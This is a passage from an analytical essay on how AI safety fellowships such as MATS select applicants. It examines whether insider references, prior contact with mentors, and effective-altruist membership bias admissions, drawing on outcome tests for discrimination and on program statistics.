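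A useful reference could also look useless among fellows because mentors already took it into account when admitting them. Suppose mentors give an applicant half a point of credit for a safety referee. The weakest fellow admitted with one will then score half a point lower on the rest of the application than the weakest fellow admitted without one. If the credit was deserved, the two will do equally good work. Comparing them later will show no benefit from the referee, even though the referee helped mentors pick the right applicants. Similarly, MATS found in three cohorts that a coding test predicted who got in but not how mentors later rated them, and called this a paradox. Part of the explanation may be that fellows with poor coding scores got in because they were good at other things.

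### Testing for favoritism

If two applicants on the borderline do equally well after admission, the selector was probably right to treat them as equals. The economist Gary Becker built a test of discrimination on this idea in 1957. Gaebler and Goel (2024), in *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination*, explain it with bank loans. If Black borrowers repay their loans more often than white borrowers, the bank has probably held Black applicants to a higher standard by lending only to the exceptionally reliable ones. This is called an *outcome test* because it compares how people did after selection instead of how many were selected.

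For MATS, the test would indicate favoritism toward insiders if fellows with safety referees did worse than the others, but they did slightly better. Few people would believe the literal interpretation, that mentors favored outsiders by setting a higher bar for applicants with safety referees, and there are good reasons to doubt it.

The outcome test requires results for borderline cases, but MATS reports an average over everyone admitted. That average includes fellows who were far above the bar, and one group may have more of them than the other. In an example from Gaebler and Goel, a bank lends to anyone with at least a 50% chance of repaying, regardless of group. Borrowers from one group repay 71% of the time and those from the other 64%, because the first group has more very safe borrowers. An outcome test would wrongly indicate that the bank discriminates. *The Problem of Infra-marginality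 in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2016) found in data on 4.5 million police stops in North Carolina that this problem can produce misleading results in practice.

The referee model predicts the same pattern at MATS. When the selector used a bar of 1.5 for everyone, the insiders who got in had an average quality of 1.84 and the outsiders 1.72. Fellows with safety referees should therefore be better on average even if their mentor is entirely fair, but their higher average could also hide some favoritism. The selector could lower the bar for insiders to about 1.37, admitting 5.3% of them instead of 3.8%, before the two averages became equal. Until then, insiders would still have the higher average, and an outcome test would not detect the favoritism.

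Gaebler and Goel suggest combining the outcome test with each group's acceptance rate. If selectors accept a smaller share of one group, and the people they accept from it do better, that group has probably faced a higher bar. They argue that under a common bar, a group with stronger applicants would have both a higher acceptance rate and better results, so stronger applicants would not explain a low acceptance rate together with better results.

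At MATS, applicants with safety referees were more likely to be ranked, which suggests a lower bar for them, but fellows with safety referees got higher ratings, which suggests a higher one. The combined test is inconclusive when the two measures conflict like this. The figures also come from different cohorts, as MATS has published ranking rates by type of referee for summer 2026 and ratings for the cohort before it.

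Agreement between the measures would not have been conclusive either. The combined test requires that the proportion of applicants who belong to one of the groups either keep rising or keep falling as selectors' estimates rise. Gaebler and Goel found that this roughly holds in data on lending, law schools, bail and policing, but they warn that it can fail when one group is easier to judge than the other. In their example, a bank with a single 50% standard approves 38% of one group and 50% of the other, and the first group repays more often, so the test wrongly indicates discrimination. Familiar referees create this situation by making insiders easier to judge, which puts more insiders among both the very highest and the very lowest estimates.

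The ratings are another difficulty, since most came from the mentors who had chosen the fellows. A mentor who took someone on a colleague's recommendation has a reason to see the choice as a good one, and may also have started with higher expectations. Each rating averages four scores, for domain skill, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and mission alignment. Someone who has already worked with a safety organization should find it easier to score well on the last two. If fellows with safety referees were two-thirds of a point ahead on each of those and level on skill and execution, the overall gap would be the third of a point that MATS found. The gap would then reflect their previous exposure to the field rather than the quality of their research.

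MATS has not published the gap for each score separately, and separate figures might not help much. According to MATS's *Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?*, a single factor accounted for 69% of the variation in the four scores in that cohort. MATS attributes this to a halo effect, in which a mentor's general impression of a fellow affects every score. Another possible explanation is that fellows who are good at research tend to be good at the rest too. But if MATS is right, a mentor who is pleased with a fellow's commitment to the mission may also give her a higher mark for research.

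An independent measure of performance would avoid this problem, but MATS doesn't yet have a good one. Reviewers graded the research plans that fellows wrote during the program, but MATS's *Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?* found that that cohort's grades correlated at only 0.06 with mentors' ratings and 0.04 with whether the fellow went on to publish. Publications may become more informative with time, since only 14% of the cohort had any when MATS did the analysis, about six months after the program.

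The rankings may offer a better way to test for favoritism. *An Outcome Test of Discrimination for Ranked Lists* (2021) adapts Becker's test to compare people ranked next to each other on the same list. An unbiased ranker should not put someone above a person they expect to do better. MATS could find cases where a stream ranked an applicant with a safety referee just above one without, and compare how the two performed. If the lower-ranked applicants did better on average, mentors would have been giving safety referees too much weight. Neighbors on a list are usually close in quality, so this comparison is closer to a test of borderline cases than an average over all fellows is, although it could still miss a small bias.

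The test works best with long lists, but most streams take only a few people. Both applicants in a pair would also have to be admitted, and someone other than the mentor who ranked them would have to judge their work. MATS would probably need several cohorts to collect enough pairs. A program could collect them sooner by also tracking the applicants it narrowly rejected, many of whom go on to do research elsewhere.

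## When mentors or organizers already know the applicant

A selector who already knows an applicant has their own opinion of that person, in addition to any given in references. How useful that opinion is depends on whether the two have worked together or only know each other socially.

Unlike someone who has only met a student socially, a mentor who has supervised her experiments knows what she does when one fails, whether she notices her own mistakes and whether she finishes what she starts. Ulrik Horn came to value this kind of knowledge while checking up on possible partners and funders in EA. In *What I've learned from informal background checks in EA*, he recommends asking people who worked directly with the person, ideally when things weren't going perfectly, what went wrong, how the person handled it and whether they would work closely with that person again.

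Selectors who are friends with an applicant often know what she cares about and whether she keeps her promises. *EA is too reliant on personal connections* (2022) says that an employer can more quickly trust a friend, or a friend's friend, to share the employer's values, but it also argues that personal trust is easier to abuse in organizations built entirely on it. Social contact is also poor evidence of research ability. An applicant can be excellent company but bad at designing experiments, and selectors who like her may not notice that their good impression comes from enjoying her company.

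### Neel Nanda's trainees

The clearest figures on prior contact concern people who trained with Neel Nanda, a Google DeepMind researcher who runs his own selection for MATS. He works on interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models. *I am looking for people who want to be supervised by me* (Nanda, 2025) describes the selection in the round before summer 2026. Applicants spent about 12 hours, and at most 20, on an interpretability problem of their choice and sent him a write-up. The best 32 or so then did five weeks of paid online training, which ended with a two-week research sprint in pairs. Nanda chose about eight of them for the 12-week fellowship, largely on the quality of their sprint projects.

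Nanda says he wants the most promising people rather than those who look best on paper, though he calls his judgments of potential "super noisy". Five of his eight summer 2025 fellows had little previous experience with interpretability.

*Neel Nanda's MATS Summer 2026 Applications Open!* (Ha, 2025) gives the same numbers for summer 2026. Nanda planned to announce his trainees around January 12, train them from February 2 to March 6 and pick his fellows in mid-March. The general MATS application stayed open until January 18, so trainees could also apply to other mentors. Twenty-three of them appear in the general pool, and MATS's *Did the special-advance pathways add value?* compares them with other applicants.

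| Group | People | Ranked | Share ranked | Average composite score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All empirical-track applicants who reached mentors | 791 | 147 | 19% | 2.46 |
| Nanda trainees who passed the composite cut | 9 | 5 | 56% | 2.87 |
| Nanda trainees who missed it | 14 | 8 | 57% | 2.12 |
| Advanced for a top coding-test score | 14 | 5 | 36% | 2.55 |
| Advanced on a language model's advice, for streams other than Nanda's | 118 | 13 | 11% | 2.25 |
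| Missed the cut and had no special route | 892 | 0 | 0% | 1.78 |

In all, streams ranked 13 of the 23 trainees. Among people who missed the composite cut, streams ranked eight of the 14 trainees and none of the 892 others, but they engaged only 11 of those others, so almost none could have been ranked. The 791 applicants who reached mentors are a fairer comparison, and streams ranked 19% of them. If each of the 14 trainees had had the same chance, streams would have ranked eight or more of them only about once in 700 times. The gap is therefore unlikely to be luck, even though the group is tiny.

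The composite score also made no visible difference among the trainees, since streams ranked almost the same share of those who passed the cut as of those who missed it. With so few people, a large difference could still go unnoticed, as the margins of error run from roughly 30% to 80% for both groups.

MATS says the 14 trainees' scores were clearly under the cutoff and therefore concludes that the composite was right to place them below the bar. But it gives the cutoff as 0.00 and the trainees' average as 2.12, so one of its figures must be wrong. Their average was higher than that of the other rejected applicants and lower than that of the applicants who reached mentors. Other mentors disagreed with the composite too. In MATS's *How consistent are streams with the central composite?*, which leaves Nanda out, seven of 25 streams ranked their applicants in an order that ran against the score.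 Most of these streams ranked 12 people or fewer, so some of the disagreement is probably noise.

MATS doesn't report which streams ranked the trainees. Nanda had about eight places, so around five or more of the 13 must have been on his waiting list or on other mentors' lists. In summer 2025, five trainees whom Nanda did not take found other MATS mentors through the training. For summer 2026, the program page listed a stream run by Arthur Conmy, a former fellow of Nanda's who leads a team under him at DeepMind. According to MATS, Conmy planned to interview people from the sprint whom Nanda couldn't work with. So doing well in front of one mentor can also get a trainee an interview with that mentor's colleague.

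A stranger could enter Nanda's training by sending him a good write-up, and their contact after that was mostly research, so friendship doesn't explain these results well. Nanda may have known some trainees beforehand, but they got no credit for it under the published process.

It is harder to say how much of the trainees' success came from a mentor having watched them. They had already passed a demanding research test that most of the general pool had not taken, and they then had five weeks to improve. A mentor who had never met them but had read their sprint reports might have ranked them just as highly. Either way, the trainees' research is what counted. The mentors thought the composite gave many trainees too little credit for it, but these figures can't show whether they were right.

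Strangers can become known to a mentor this way, but it takes a lot of their time. The first task alone takes longer than many entire applications. Nanda warns that people with full-time jobs may struggle to fit in the training, and most of its events are between 5 and 8 p.m. in Britain, which is the middle of the night in much of Asia. Other programs use shorter tests. According to yeedrag, Astra gives applicants to its empirical track a research topic and five hours to form hypotheses, run experiments and prepare a 30-minute presentation. A selector can't learn from five hours of work how someone recovers from a month of failed research, but can see how an unknown applicant does research.

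### People who have applied before

Returning applicants are a weaker case of prior contact, because a mentor may remember someone from an earlier round. In MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?*, they did better overall. About 49% of returning applicants and 31% of first-timers reached mentors in the empirical track, a ratio of 1.6. Mentors then ranked 25.9% of the returning applicants they saw and 14.6% of the first-timers, a ratio of 1.8. These counts suggest that mentors' decisions added at least as much to the gap as the earlier stages did, although the paper attributes most of it to the earlier stages.

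The composite score doesn't explain the mentors' preference, since the two groups' averages were nearly equal by that stage (2.51 and 2.44). Mentors may have remembered people they had liked and narrowly turned down. Returning applicants may also have spent the year on research that the rubric undervalued, or learned what particular mentors look for. It would be much easier to tell these explanations apart if MATS had recorded which mentors had seen the returning applicants and how far they got, but it asked only whether people had applied before.

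### The work of vetting a stranger

Knowing an applicant also saves the selector time. Alex Altair is an independent researcher who co-leads Dovetail, a small group that does mathematical research on agents (systems that act to achieve goals). In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, he says that he has to vet "a random person" who applies to the group, but that with someone he already knows, "it's just so much easier".

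For its 2025 fellowship, Dovetail planned to vet applicants through a 20-minute conversation, an hour-long interview about possible projects, a written proposal that should take 6 to 10 hours, and an hour-long discussion of the proposal. Dovetail paid £200 for the proposal, compared with about £6,900 for ten weeks of full-time work at the advertised rate. It still regarded the ten weeks as an extended work trial, after which it would decide whether to keep people for a year, based partly on how well they fit into "the group culture". Knowing an applicant socially could help predict that fit, but it could also lead a group to prefer people who resemble its members.

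Altair's remark is about convenience, and an applicant who is easy to assess isn't necessarily a good one, though a busy selector can mistake one for the other. If vetting a stranger takes a week of interviews and emails while a former colleague needs no vetting, the colleague may get the place without anyone having compared the two applicants.

In *Report and retrospective on the Dovetail fellowship*, Altair reports that 14 people applied to the group's first fellowship, and that he interviewed four and accepted three. A fourth place went automatically to someone from a project he had led at AI Safety Camp, a program in which volunteers join a researcher's project. Altair was impressed by the applicants and wished he had the money to take more of them, so the automatic place may have kept one of them out.

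Convenience wasn't the only reason, though. Altair found that new people needed about three months to learn the background, which was as long as the fellowship was planned to last. Someone who had already spent three months on his earlier project could start research sooner. A group that wants results has good reason to value that head start, but a program meant to bring people into the field has reason to give the place to someone without it.

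Altair's reasons for rejecting applicants suggest that knowing the selector also helps people decide whether and how to apply. Some applicants had research interests too far from his, some knew too little mathematics, and some were too advanced for him to help, which few strangers would expect to be a problem. Anyone who had talked to him for half an hour could have learned this and either changed their application or not applied. Altair thought many of the poor matches were people applying to anything related to AI, and suspected they had seen the advertisement in large Slack workspaces.

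### When the organizer prefers a familiar referee

An organizer who doesn't know an applicant may still want a reference from someone the organizer knows. In the comments on *EA is too reliant on personal connections*, a forum user said a program had explicitly asked applicants for a referee whom the head organizer knew personally. The user later corrected the wording to something like "preferably someone who [organizer] knows". The program had rejected the user twice, and they couldn't tell whether the lack of such a referee was the reason.

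This is one person's memory of an unnamed program, which may not have been in AI safety. The correction matters because outsiders are eligible under a preference but not under a requirement. The user saw little difference, expecting selectors to act on a preference they state. An organizer could defend the preference by arguing that praise is easier to interpret when it comes from someone they know. But stating the preference on a form also affects who applies. A strong applicant who knows nobody in the organizer's circle may see it and decide not to apply, without the organizer knowing.

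Another commenter preferred how EA Funds, a grantmaker, asks for references. The commenter thought its form makes clear that being in the fund managers' network is useful but not required.

### Asking people the applicant did not name

The selector can also look for mutual acquaintances without involving the applicant. Michelle Hutchinson, who has hired staff and made grants in EA for more than ten years, defends the practice in *Some surprising hiring practices I follow*. She argues that a large company can absorb a mediocre employee but a start-up may fail because of one, and the organizations she has in mind are closer to start-ups. People in their small professional world also expect to work together again, which gives them a reason to be honest with each other.

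Hutchinson's ideal informal referee has worked with both her and the applicant. She can then judge how much weight to give the referee's praise, because she knows how good they are at the relevant skills and how effusive they tend to be. Horn writes that references chosen by the applicant "tell you little", but admits to asking trusted friends partly because it's quicker than finding a stranger.

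Hutchinson applies similar reasoning to conflicts of interest. One organization she worked for barred departing employees from helping to choose their replacements, in case they favored people like themselves. She thought this "kind of crazy", because nobody knew more about what the job required. A researcher in the same lab as a grant applicant knows how good the applicant is, but also gains prestige if the lab wins more grants, and close colleagues usually like each other. Excluding everyone with a conflict would exclude many of the best-informed people. Hutchinson would rather hear from them, find out how serious the conflict is and give their opinion less weight.

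How much to discount a reference for personal ties is a matter of judgment, and discounting works best when one person provides the reference and another makes the decision. A MATS mentor who has already supervised an applicant does both, and it's difficult to discount your own fondness for someone by the right amount. But mentors have a strong incentive to choose well. Nanda spends an hour and a half a week with each pair of fellows, or 18 hours over the program, and taking on a weak friend would waste much of that time.

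The most substantial reply to Hutchinson came from a commenter with hiring experience, who agreed that informal references are useful but worried that they were becoming more common and thought they could be "really biasing". The commenter now declines most requests for them and usually asks the hiring manager to get the candidate's consent first. The commenter felt that candidates would not be okay with many informal references if they knew about them.

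Consent matters most when the selector contacts a current employer. Hiring managers had asked the commenter about people who reported to the commenter at the time. Those employees had often already mentioned that they were looking for other jobs, but if they hadn't, the request would have revealed it. Holloway's *Checking References*, a general hiring guide, says to always get the candidate's consent before contacting anyone at their current employer. A fellowship applicant can face the same risk if she hasn't told her manager or doctoral supervisor that she may leave.

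Legal agreements can also limit what commenters say. An employer that dismissed the applicant may have signed an agreement not to disparage them, so the commenter might have to refuse a reference and be unable to explain why. A selector who hears only "I'd rather not comment" may assume the worst about the applicant, who won't know that anyone asked.

An informal check works only if the selector and the applicant have an acquaintance in common, and an applicant from outside the field may have none. The selector then hears detailed praise of other applicants but nothing about her. Asking around can also hurt insiders, because one former colleague with a grudge can do a lot of damage in a private conversation.

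The same commenter had noticed that their most successful past hires almost always came from following a well-designed process. Departing from it had gone well only when the commenter had worked extensively with the person before. Asked whether this supported hiring people you already know, the commenter said it was some evidence for doing so. Such hires carry less risk of a bad outcome but probably also less chance of an exceptional one, because anyone knows only a small fraction of the people who could do the job.

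For the commenter, extensive work together justified setting the usual process aside, but the commenter made no such exception for casual impressions. This is one manager's recollection, but the same distinction appears in the results for Nanda's trainees. Hutchinson, who is more willing to depart from standard practice, also warns that doing so can lead people to trust their intuitions too much.

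### Jobs outside research

Personal connections seem to matter even more in hiring for operations, management and similar work. In 2026, a small team of people trying to move into such roles approached about 20 AI safety organizations. They based their findings on seven interviews and one written reply, which came from at most seven people because one person was interviewed twice.

Four participants said that a personal connection was the most common way people got hired, and all but one of the others implied it. Sometimes the organization approached someone it already knew, a departing employee recommended a successor, or the two sides had met at a conference. Organizations had tried advertising openly, but often got few applications or candidates who knew too little about the field. Participants also trusted written applications less now that anyone can produce one with a language model,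 which makes it harder for a capable stranger to stand out on paper.

This preference caused problems. At one organization, people with research backgrounds ran operations and made mistakes that others had to correct. Another organization hired a senior professional with no AI safety experience, who learned enough about the field within weeks and became very effective. For operations jobs, participants relied mainly on practical work tests, regardless of how important they thought a candidate's commitment to the mission was. These tests at least let outsiders show their ability once they are being considered.

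Eight responses are too few to show how common any of this is. The sample leaned toward governance and field-building organizations and included few technical research groups, and the interviewers had a personal interest in finding that entry was too restricted. The interviews also concerned jobs, which often attract few applicants, while MATS has more than 2,000.

Some of the organizations found their research managers among participants in earlier fellowships, which affects what admission to a program is worth.

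## Whether effective altruist or rationalist membership counts

An applicant who knows none of a program's mentors can still belong to the community that many of them come from. She may have read LessWrong for years or run a student EA group. If this helps her get in, one possible reason is that selectors like to admit fellow members. Another is that members are more likely than most people to have mission alignment, which in these programs mainly means taking catastrophic risks from AI seriously and wanting to reduce them. Members also know the field's vocabulary, which selectors can easily mistake for understanding.

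Someone who hires for an organization in the field drew this last distinction in an online discussion, saying that candidates needed to know the idea that AI development might become very fast, but not the insiders' term for it, "takeoff speed". The same person thought that EA and AI safety groups had hired too much from their own circles. An interviewer can easily explain a term and see whether the candidate follows. On a written form, an applicant who understands the idea but describes it in her own words may look less prepared than one who has only learned the phrase.

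### What programs ask for

Several programs describe themselves as open to nearly everyone. MATS told applicants for winter 2027 that it welcomes all backgrounds and doesn't require prior AI safety experience. ERA says "Anyone!" can apply, but adds that it wants fellows committed to its mission. Neither statement mentions EA. SPAR requires no research experience, and Pivotal tells applicants that a strong match with a particular mentor can often matter more than their overall background. The Horizon Fellowship, which places people in technology policy roles in Washington, asks for an interest in emerging technology but doesn't require policy experience.

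But these statements are mostly about experience, and a program that admits beginners can still prefer beginners from EA. The backgrounds of past participants are somewhat better evidence. LASR Labs' past participants include engineers with a decade at Google and people with doctorates in chemistry or physics who had never worked directly on AI safety. LASR describes only their careers, though, so some of them may have been EA members.

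Programs are more demanding about motivation. MATS wants people who are committed to alignment, security and responsible governance, "not just a general career in AI", and who already know the main models of AI risk. It advises applicants to connect with the alignment community and recommends LessWrong, 80,000 Hours and the EA Opportunities Board, among other resources. An outsider can follow all of this advice, but doing so will make her look much more like a member by the time she applies.

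Anthropic says it cares much more about applicants' ability to do research than about their credentials. *Anthropic Fellows Program 2026*, an outside website's summary of the call for earlier cohorts, also lists enthusiasm for reducing catastrophic AI risks.

A program with a narrow purpose can ask for something much more specific than EA membership. The Center on Long-Term Risk, in London, works on preventing vast future suffering. Its *CLR Summer Research Fellowship 2026* was mainly for people seriously considering a move into that research. People with other motivations could apply, but the Center said the bar for them "will likely be higher". Many EA members have no such plans, so they would likely have faced the higher bar too.

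*Applications open Better Futures Fellowship summer 2026* contains the most explicit request for EA knowledge. The program combines five weeks of discussion with a four-week project. It seeks, among others, people who know EA principles and "cause prioritization" (comparing problems by how much good one could do by working on them) and who are working in AI safety or considering it. It also seeks people already engaged with AI safety. Even the request for EA knowledge does not mention membership in the EA community.

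Members can have an advantage even when a program doesn't care about membership. In early 2025, an applicant to ARENA asked whether two questions on its form called for lengthy research, or whether being able to answer within 60 to 90 minutes was part of the test. ARENA replied that it wanted evidence of substantial engagement with AI safety research agendas, and that the answers shouldn't take hours for anyone "engaged consistently on LessWrong/Alignment Forum". Anyone can read the forums for free, but an equally good programmer who has never opened them has to spend a weekend catching up on what a regular reader can answer from memory, and may decide that the form isn't meant for her.

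Programs can reduce this advantage by explaining what they mean. ERA values "reasoning transparency and epistemic humility above all else", phrases that are familiar to anyone who reads EA writing but fairly opaque to most other people. In the same answer, ERA explains in ordinary words that it wants to see how applicants think through a problem and where they admit the limits of their knowledge. LASR refers applicants to a published guide for what it means by technical and research ability.

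### How many participants are members

Finding out whether membership affects admission would require asking applicants whether they consider themselves effective altruists or rationalists and then comparing acceptance rates, because what programs ask for doesn't show whom they admit. The MATS analyses of summer 2026 don't include this information. The closest substitute is BlueDot's acceptance rates for people who came from LessWrong, LinkedIn and other sources. But people can find a course through a forum without considering themselves part of its community, and effective altruists can find one through an advertisement.

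The timing of such a survey would matter a lot. ARENA judged its early 2025 course partly by whether it integrated participants with the existing AI safety community. If a program succeeds at this, many of its alumni will have joined the community because they were admitted. The survey would therefore need to measure what share of accepted applicants, and what share of rejected ones, already identified as members when they applied.

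### The MATS risk ranking

MATS measured something close to mission alignment. It had applicants rank AI risks, then scored each ranking from 0 to 100 against its reference order. It wanted to know whether applicants were working on AI safety "for the right reasons". An internal memo by Chris Ackerman had argued for filtering more aggressively on this.

The table divides applicants into fifths by their score. MATS published the first three columns of figures, and the last follows from them.

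| Fifth of applicants | Average score | Engaged by at least one stream | Ranked by at least one stream | Ranked, among those engaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 40.5 | 15.8% | 3.8% | 24% |
| Second | 57.9 | 18.5% | 5.3% | 28% |
| Third | 69.7 | 26.1% | 8.4% | 32% |
| Fourth | 81.2 | 26.9% | 10.5% | 39% |
| Highest | 94.8 | 30.7% | 15.1% | 49% |

Streams ranked applicants in the highest fifth four times as often as those in the lowest, and the score predicted ranking with an AUC of 0.65. The last column shows that among applicants whom a stream had already engaged, those in the highest fifth were still twice as likely to be ranked. So about half of the fourfold gap arose after mentors had started looking closely at people. This suggests that MATS is wrong to attribute most of the gap to the earlier stages, where applicants with low scores were less likely to reach mentors.

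Mentors may have been responding to applicants' views about risk, which would come up naturally in an interview. Or people who know the field well may do better in interviews and work tests. Some of the pattern could also come from differences between research tracks, since the table combines them. MATS's *Do additional Stage-2 signals add value over the composite?* reports that adding the risk score to the composite raised the AUC from 0.678 to 0.705 among empirical-track applicants who reached mentors. That would mean the risk score adds information the composite lacks, but the margin of error runs from a slight loss to a gain of 0.06.

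Applicants did not need to agree with MATS to be ranked, and agreement was far from enough to get them ranked. About 40 of the 189 ranked applicants came from the two lowest fifths for agreement. The top fifth averaged 94.8, so several hundred people must have come close to matching the reference order, but streams left 85% of that fifth unranked.

MATS also counted how many kinds of AI safety involvement each applicant listed. The count barely predicted ranking (AUC 0.53) and added nothing to the composite. It is crude, because a year in a research program adds as much to it as an introductory course does. MATS suggests replacing it with questions about depth, such as what an applicant has built, published or contributed.

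How long applicants had been involved was more informative than MATS's commentary suggests. Its table gives duration an AUC of 0.60, with a margin of error that overlaps with that of the risk ranking, while the commentary describes the AUCs for both the count and the duration as near 0.5. Only 1,235 applicants gave an answer that MATS could use, so the comparison isn't exact.

Neither the risk score nor the involvement count records membership. An EA member who disagrees with MATS's priorities would get a low risk score, and an outsider who shares them could get 100. The involvement count is weak evidence that mentors don't strongly favor members as such. EA members probably list more courses and groups than other applicants, so if mentors did strongly favor them, the count should have predicted ranking better than it did. Having a referee at an AI safety organization was associated with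 a much larger difference in ranking, which suggests that mentors care more about close working ties than about how many courses and groups an applicant has joined.

But this inference is weak, since people can have many involvements without any contact with EA. The names of the programs and courses would have helped, but a fault in the form made them unreliable. Applicants who selected "research program" got the follow-up questions for courses, and vice versa. MATS therefore can't easily check whether coming through an EA-linked group helped more than coming through, say, a university lab.

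### Understanding or conformity

MATS hasn't published the reference order or scoring method, so it's hard to say what a high score means. Suppose the list has five risks, the reference order is A, B, C, D, E, and the score is the percentage of the ten possible pairs that an applicant puts in the same order as MATS.

One applicant has read widely and concluded that C is the most urgent risk, so she answers C, A, B, D, E. A second knows about A and B from the news and guesses the rest, answering A, B, E, C, D. Each has reversed two pairs, so both score 80. A third scores 100 because a friend who did MATS last year told him roughly which risks the program considers most urgent. The real formula may differ, but any score based only on closeness to a reference order will have this problem, because it measures how much an applicant disagrees but not why.

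How serious the problem is depends on what was on the list. MATS describes reducing catastrophic AI risks as its only goal, so it can reasonably want to know whether an applicant ranks biased hiring software above the loss of human control over AI. An applicant who does either doesn't know what the program is for or doesn't share its purpose. But people who have spent years on catastrophic risks disagree about how to rank AI that escapes control, AI that helps terrorists build weapons and AI that lets a small group seize power. If the list also included these risks, marking applicants down for how they ordered them would test whether they agree with the staff who wrote the reference ranking.

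The score probably measures both knowledge and agreement. The difference between 40 and 70 could well be mostly knowledge, while the difference between 85 and 100 could be mostly agreement. The share of applicants ranked kept rising up to the highest fifth, but that doesn't prove that mentors rewarded conformity, because the people closest to the reference may also have been the best informed.

Evidence on how the summer 2026 fellows performed could help, but mentors had not yet rated them when MATS ran the analyses. If fellows with low scores did research as good as everyone else's, the case for rewarding agreement would look weaker. The usual mentor ratings would be a poor test, though, because one of their four parts is mission alignment, so a fellow could lose points twice for the same disagreement. Asking applicants to explain their top choice would more directly separate well-read applicants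 who disagree from those who are guessing. But it would also bring back some of the advantage of knowing how to answer, which seems to have made BlueDot lose a number of strong people.

### Belief in the mission and belonging to the movement

*EA is too reliant on personal connections* most clearly states the idea that a program could select for its mission without selecting for EA. The writer accepts that employers should care whether candidates believe in an organization's mission, as nearly all nonprofits do, but objects to the assumption that only EA members believe in it. EA ideas "don't have to come in a complete package", so someone can think one organization's work is extremely valuable, for reasons of their own, and have no interest in the rest of the movement. The writer, for example, shared EA values but was not yet part of the community when they joined the Berkeley Existential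 Risk Initiative.

Chris Leong replied that the post undervalued alignment. Leong argued that groups drift back toward the norm unless someone works to prevent it, and that organizations shouldn't accept a greater risk of bad hires to satisfy critics. The writer answered that relying on evidence that a candidate cares deeply about the mission, instead of "my friend is friends with this person", would make bad hires less likely. Leong then went further, arguing that EA members offer more than care for the mission because they are likely to have "a lot of useful frames", meaning ways of thinking about problems.

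The writer thought this was exaggerated and guessed that about half of the similarity people notice among EA members is shared speech and jargon. The writer also argued that few members have absorbed ways of thinking that are very rare outside EA but shared by most people who hire within it.

Neither of them had data, but the writer's two conditions are useful. A selector doesn't need membership to find a way of thinking that is common outside EA, and can't rely on membership to find one that only some members share. Economists and actuaries, for example, are routinely trained to weigh good and bad outcomes by their probabilities. Taking catastrophic AI risk seriously was once much more distinctive of EA, but as more outsiders come to share the concern, membership becomes weaker evidence of it. An applicant's essay on the subject is also better evidence of her views than her membership.

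Leong's worry about drift is harder to answer, particularly for programs that teach machine-learning skills, because a program that stopped checking motivation might end up training people for ordinary AI jobs. This is a good reason to select for mission alignment, but it supports selecting on membership only where a program has no better way to measure alignment.

Another commenter, who had dealt with other philanthropies, defended EA on different grounds, arguing that academic funders rely heavily on qualifications from elite institutions, whereas posting something useful on the EA Forum is often enough to attract attention and perhaps funding. This argument has some merit. Someone who missed the chance to attend Stanford at 18 can still start writing on LessWrong at 35 without anyone's permission, though doing so requires free time and good English.

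In 2020, a critic with about five years' experience of EA made a more fundamental criticism, questioning the value of agreement itself. The critic pointed out that EA organizations often said they wanted "value-aligned" people without defining the term. It could mean supporting EA, sharing a worldview or working on the problems the movement considers most important. The critic suspected that in practice it meant adopting enough of the community's norms, including its reading, jargon and even diet. People who met the standard could argue about details and gain respect for their critical thinking, but if they questioned something central, others might conclude that they hadn't understood it.

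According to this argument, the people who choose grantees and staff prefer those who think like them, so the definition of alignment narrows over time. Those who don't fit leave or never apply, which leaves the movement with fewer people who could notice its mistakes. The critic admitted that teams get more done when members don't have to debate basics, and wanted research on how much alignment is useful.

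The evidence for this account was mainly personal experience, along with surveys of EA members. In 2019, 81% of respondents favored consequentialism, the view that results determine whether an action is right, compared with 23% of philosophers in a separate survey. This shows that EA members are unusually alike on one question, but a movement about doing the most good will attract consequentialists whether or not anyone selects for them. The figures also cover the whole movement and don't show who gets into AI safety programs.

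Still, the argument applies well to the MATS reference order. If the order contains a mistake, the applicants most likely to have spotted it lose points for disagreeing.

One reply is that a single organization needs more agreement than a movement does, because its staff have to pursue one strategy. A program like MATS falls in between. A mentor and a fellow must agree on a three-month project, but a program with about 100 mentors doesn't need all its fellows to share one view of AI risk. Since its alumni go on to work throughout the field, the argument for tolerating disagreement seems stronger for MATS as a whole than for any one stream.

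For some work, EA membership can be a drawback. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism runs a fellowship that places journalists in newsrooms such as Bloomberg and *The Guardian*, and it expects to vet more than 2,000 applications. Tarbell often funds reporting that its staff disagree with. *Some personal thoughts about working at Tarbell* (sawyer, 2025), a staff member's account, explains that Tarbell is probably wrong about some things and won't find out by supporting only people who agree with it. Tarbell also needs to be trusted. If it filled newsrooms with reporters who all wrote about human extinction, critics would accuse it of manipulating the press, "and they'd be right".

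sawyer also found that habits EA rewards can look bad in journalism. In EA circles, openly saying that you base your career on the risk of human extinction is admirable honesty. To many journalists, it is evidence of bias. Tarbell still wants fellows who think deeply about the implications of AI, so it does select for interest in the subject. It just has good reason not to require a particular conclusion.

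### Experienced people who lack context

In April 2025, a field-builder who had talked with dozens of experienced professionals at EA conferences argued that many of them kept failing to get AI safety jobs because they lacked "context", even though they had the skills. This context included how different organizations hope to reduce risk, the movement's concepts and history, some of its books and the people who shaped it. One professional applied to be chief of staff at Open Philanthropy, was rejected after the first round and had no idea why, but said they understood after attending an EA conference.

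Context in this sense includes both knowledge that is useful for a job in AI strategy, such as why people disagree about how soon advanced AI will arrive, and knowledge that is mostly a sign of time spent in the community, such as who influenced the early rationalists. A selector might want to separate the two. The field-builder described this as how hiring works, without defending all of it, and expected some items on the list to matter less as the field grew.

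In the same account, the field-builder guessed that 30–50% of paid roles in the movement never go through a traditional open hiring round, but said that the exact figure was hard to know. Nothing suggests that anyone has counted. The guess also covers only jobs. The well-known fellowships do hold open application rounds, although a few spots may be filled another way, as with Dovetail's automatic place.

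Context may matter less in fellowships than in jobs. The field-builder thought it counted most for senior roles, where a manager may prefer a less experienced insider to an older newcomer who might argue about which risks matter. Employers can more easily teach junior people the context they need. Many fellows are early in their careers, and teaching them is part of a fellowship's purpose. LASR, for instance, spends the first week helping participants evaluate research projects and the reasons for pursuing them, although it says developing this judgment often takes years.

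Mid-career applicants, who have the strongest skills and the least familiarity with the field, are therefore the most likely to lose out. They may also be the quickest to catch up. The field-builder thought people could gain context fairly fast, and had noticed that many promising applicants whom BlueDot first rejected got in on their third attempt. It wasn't clear whether they had learned more about AI safety by then or had just put more work into the form.

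## Whether connections inform or bias selectors in other fields

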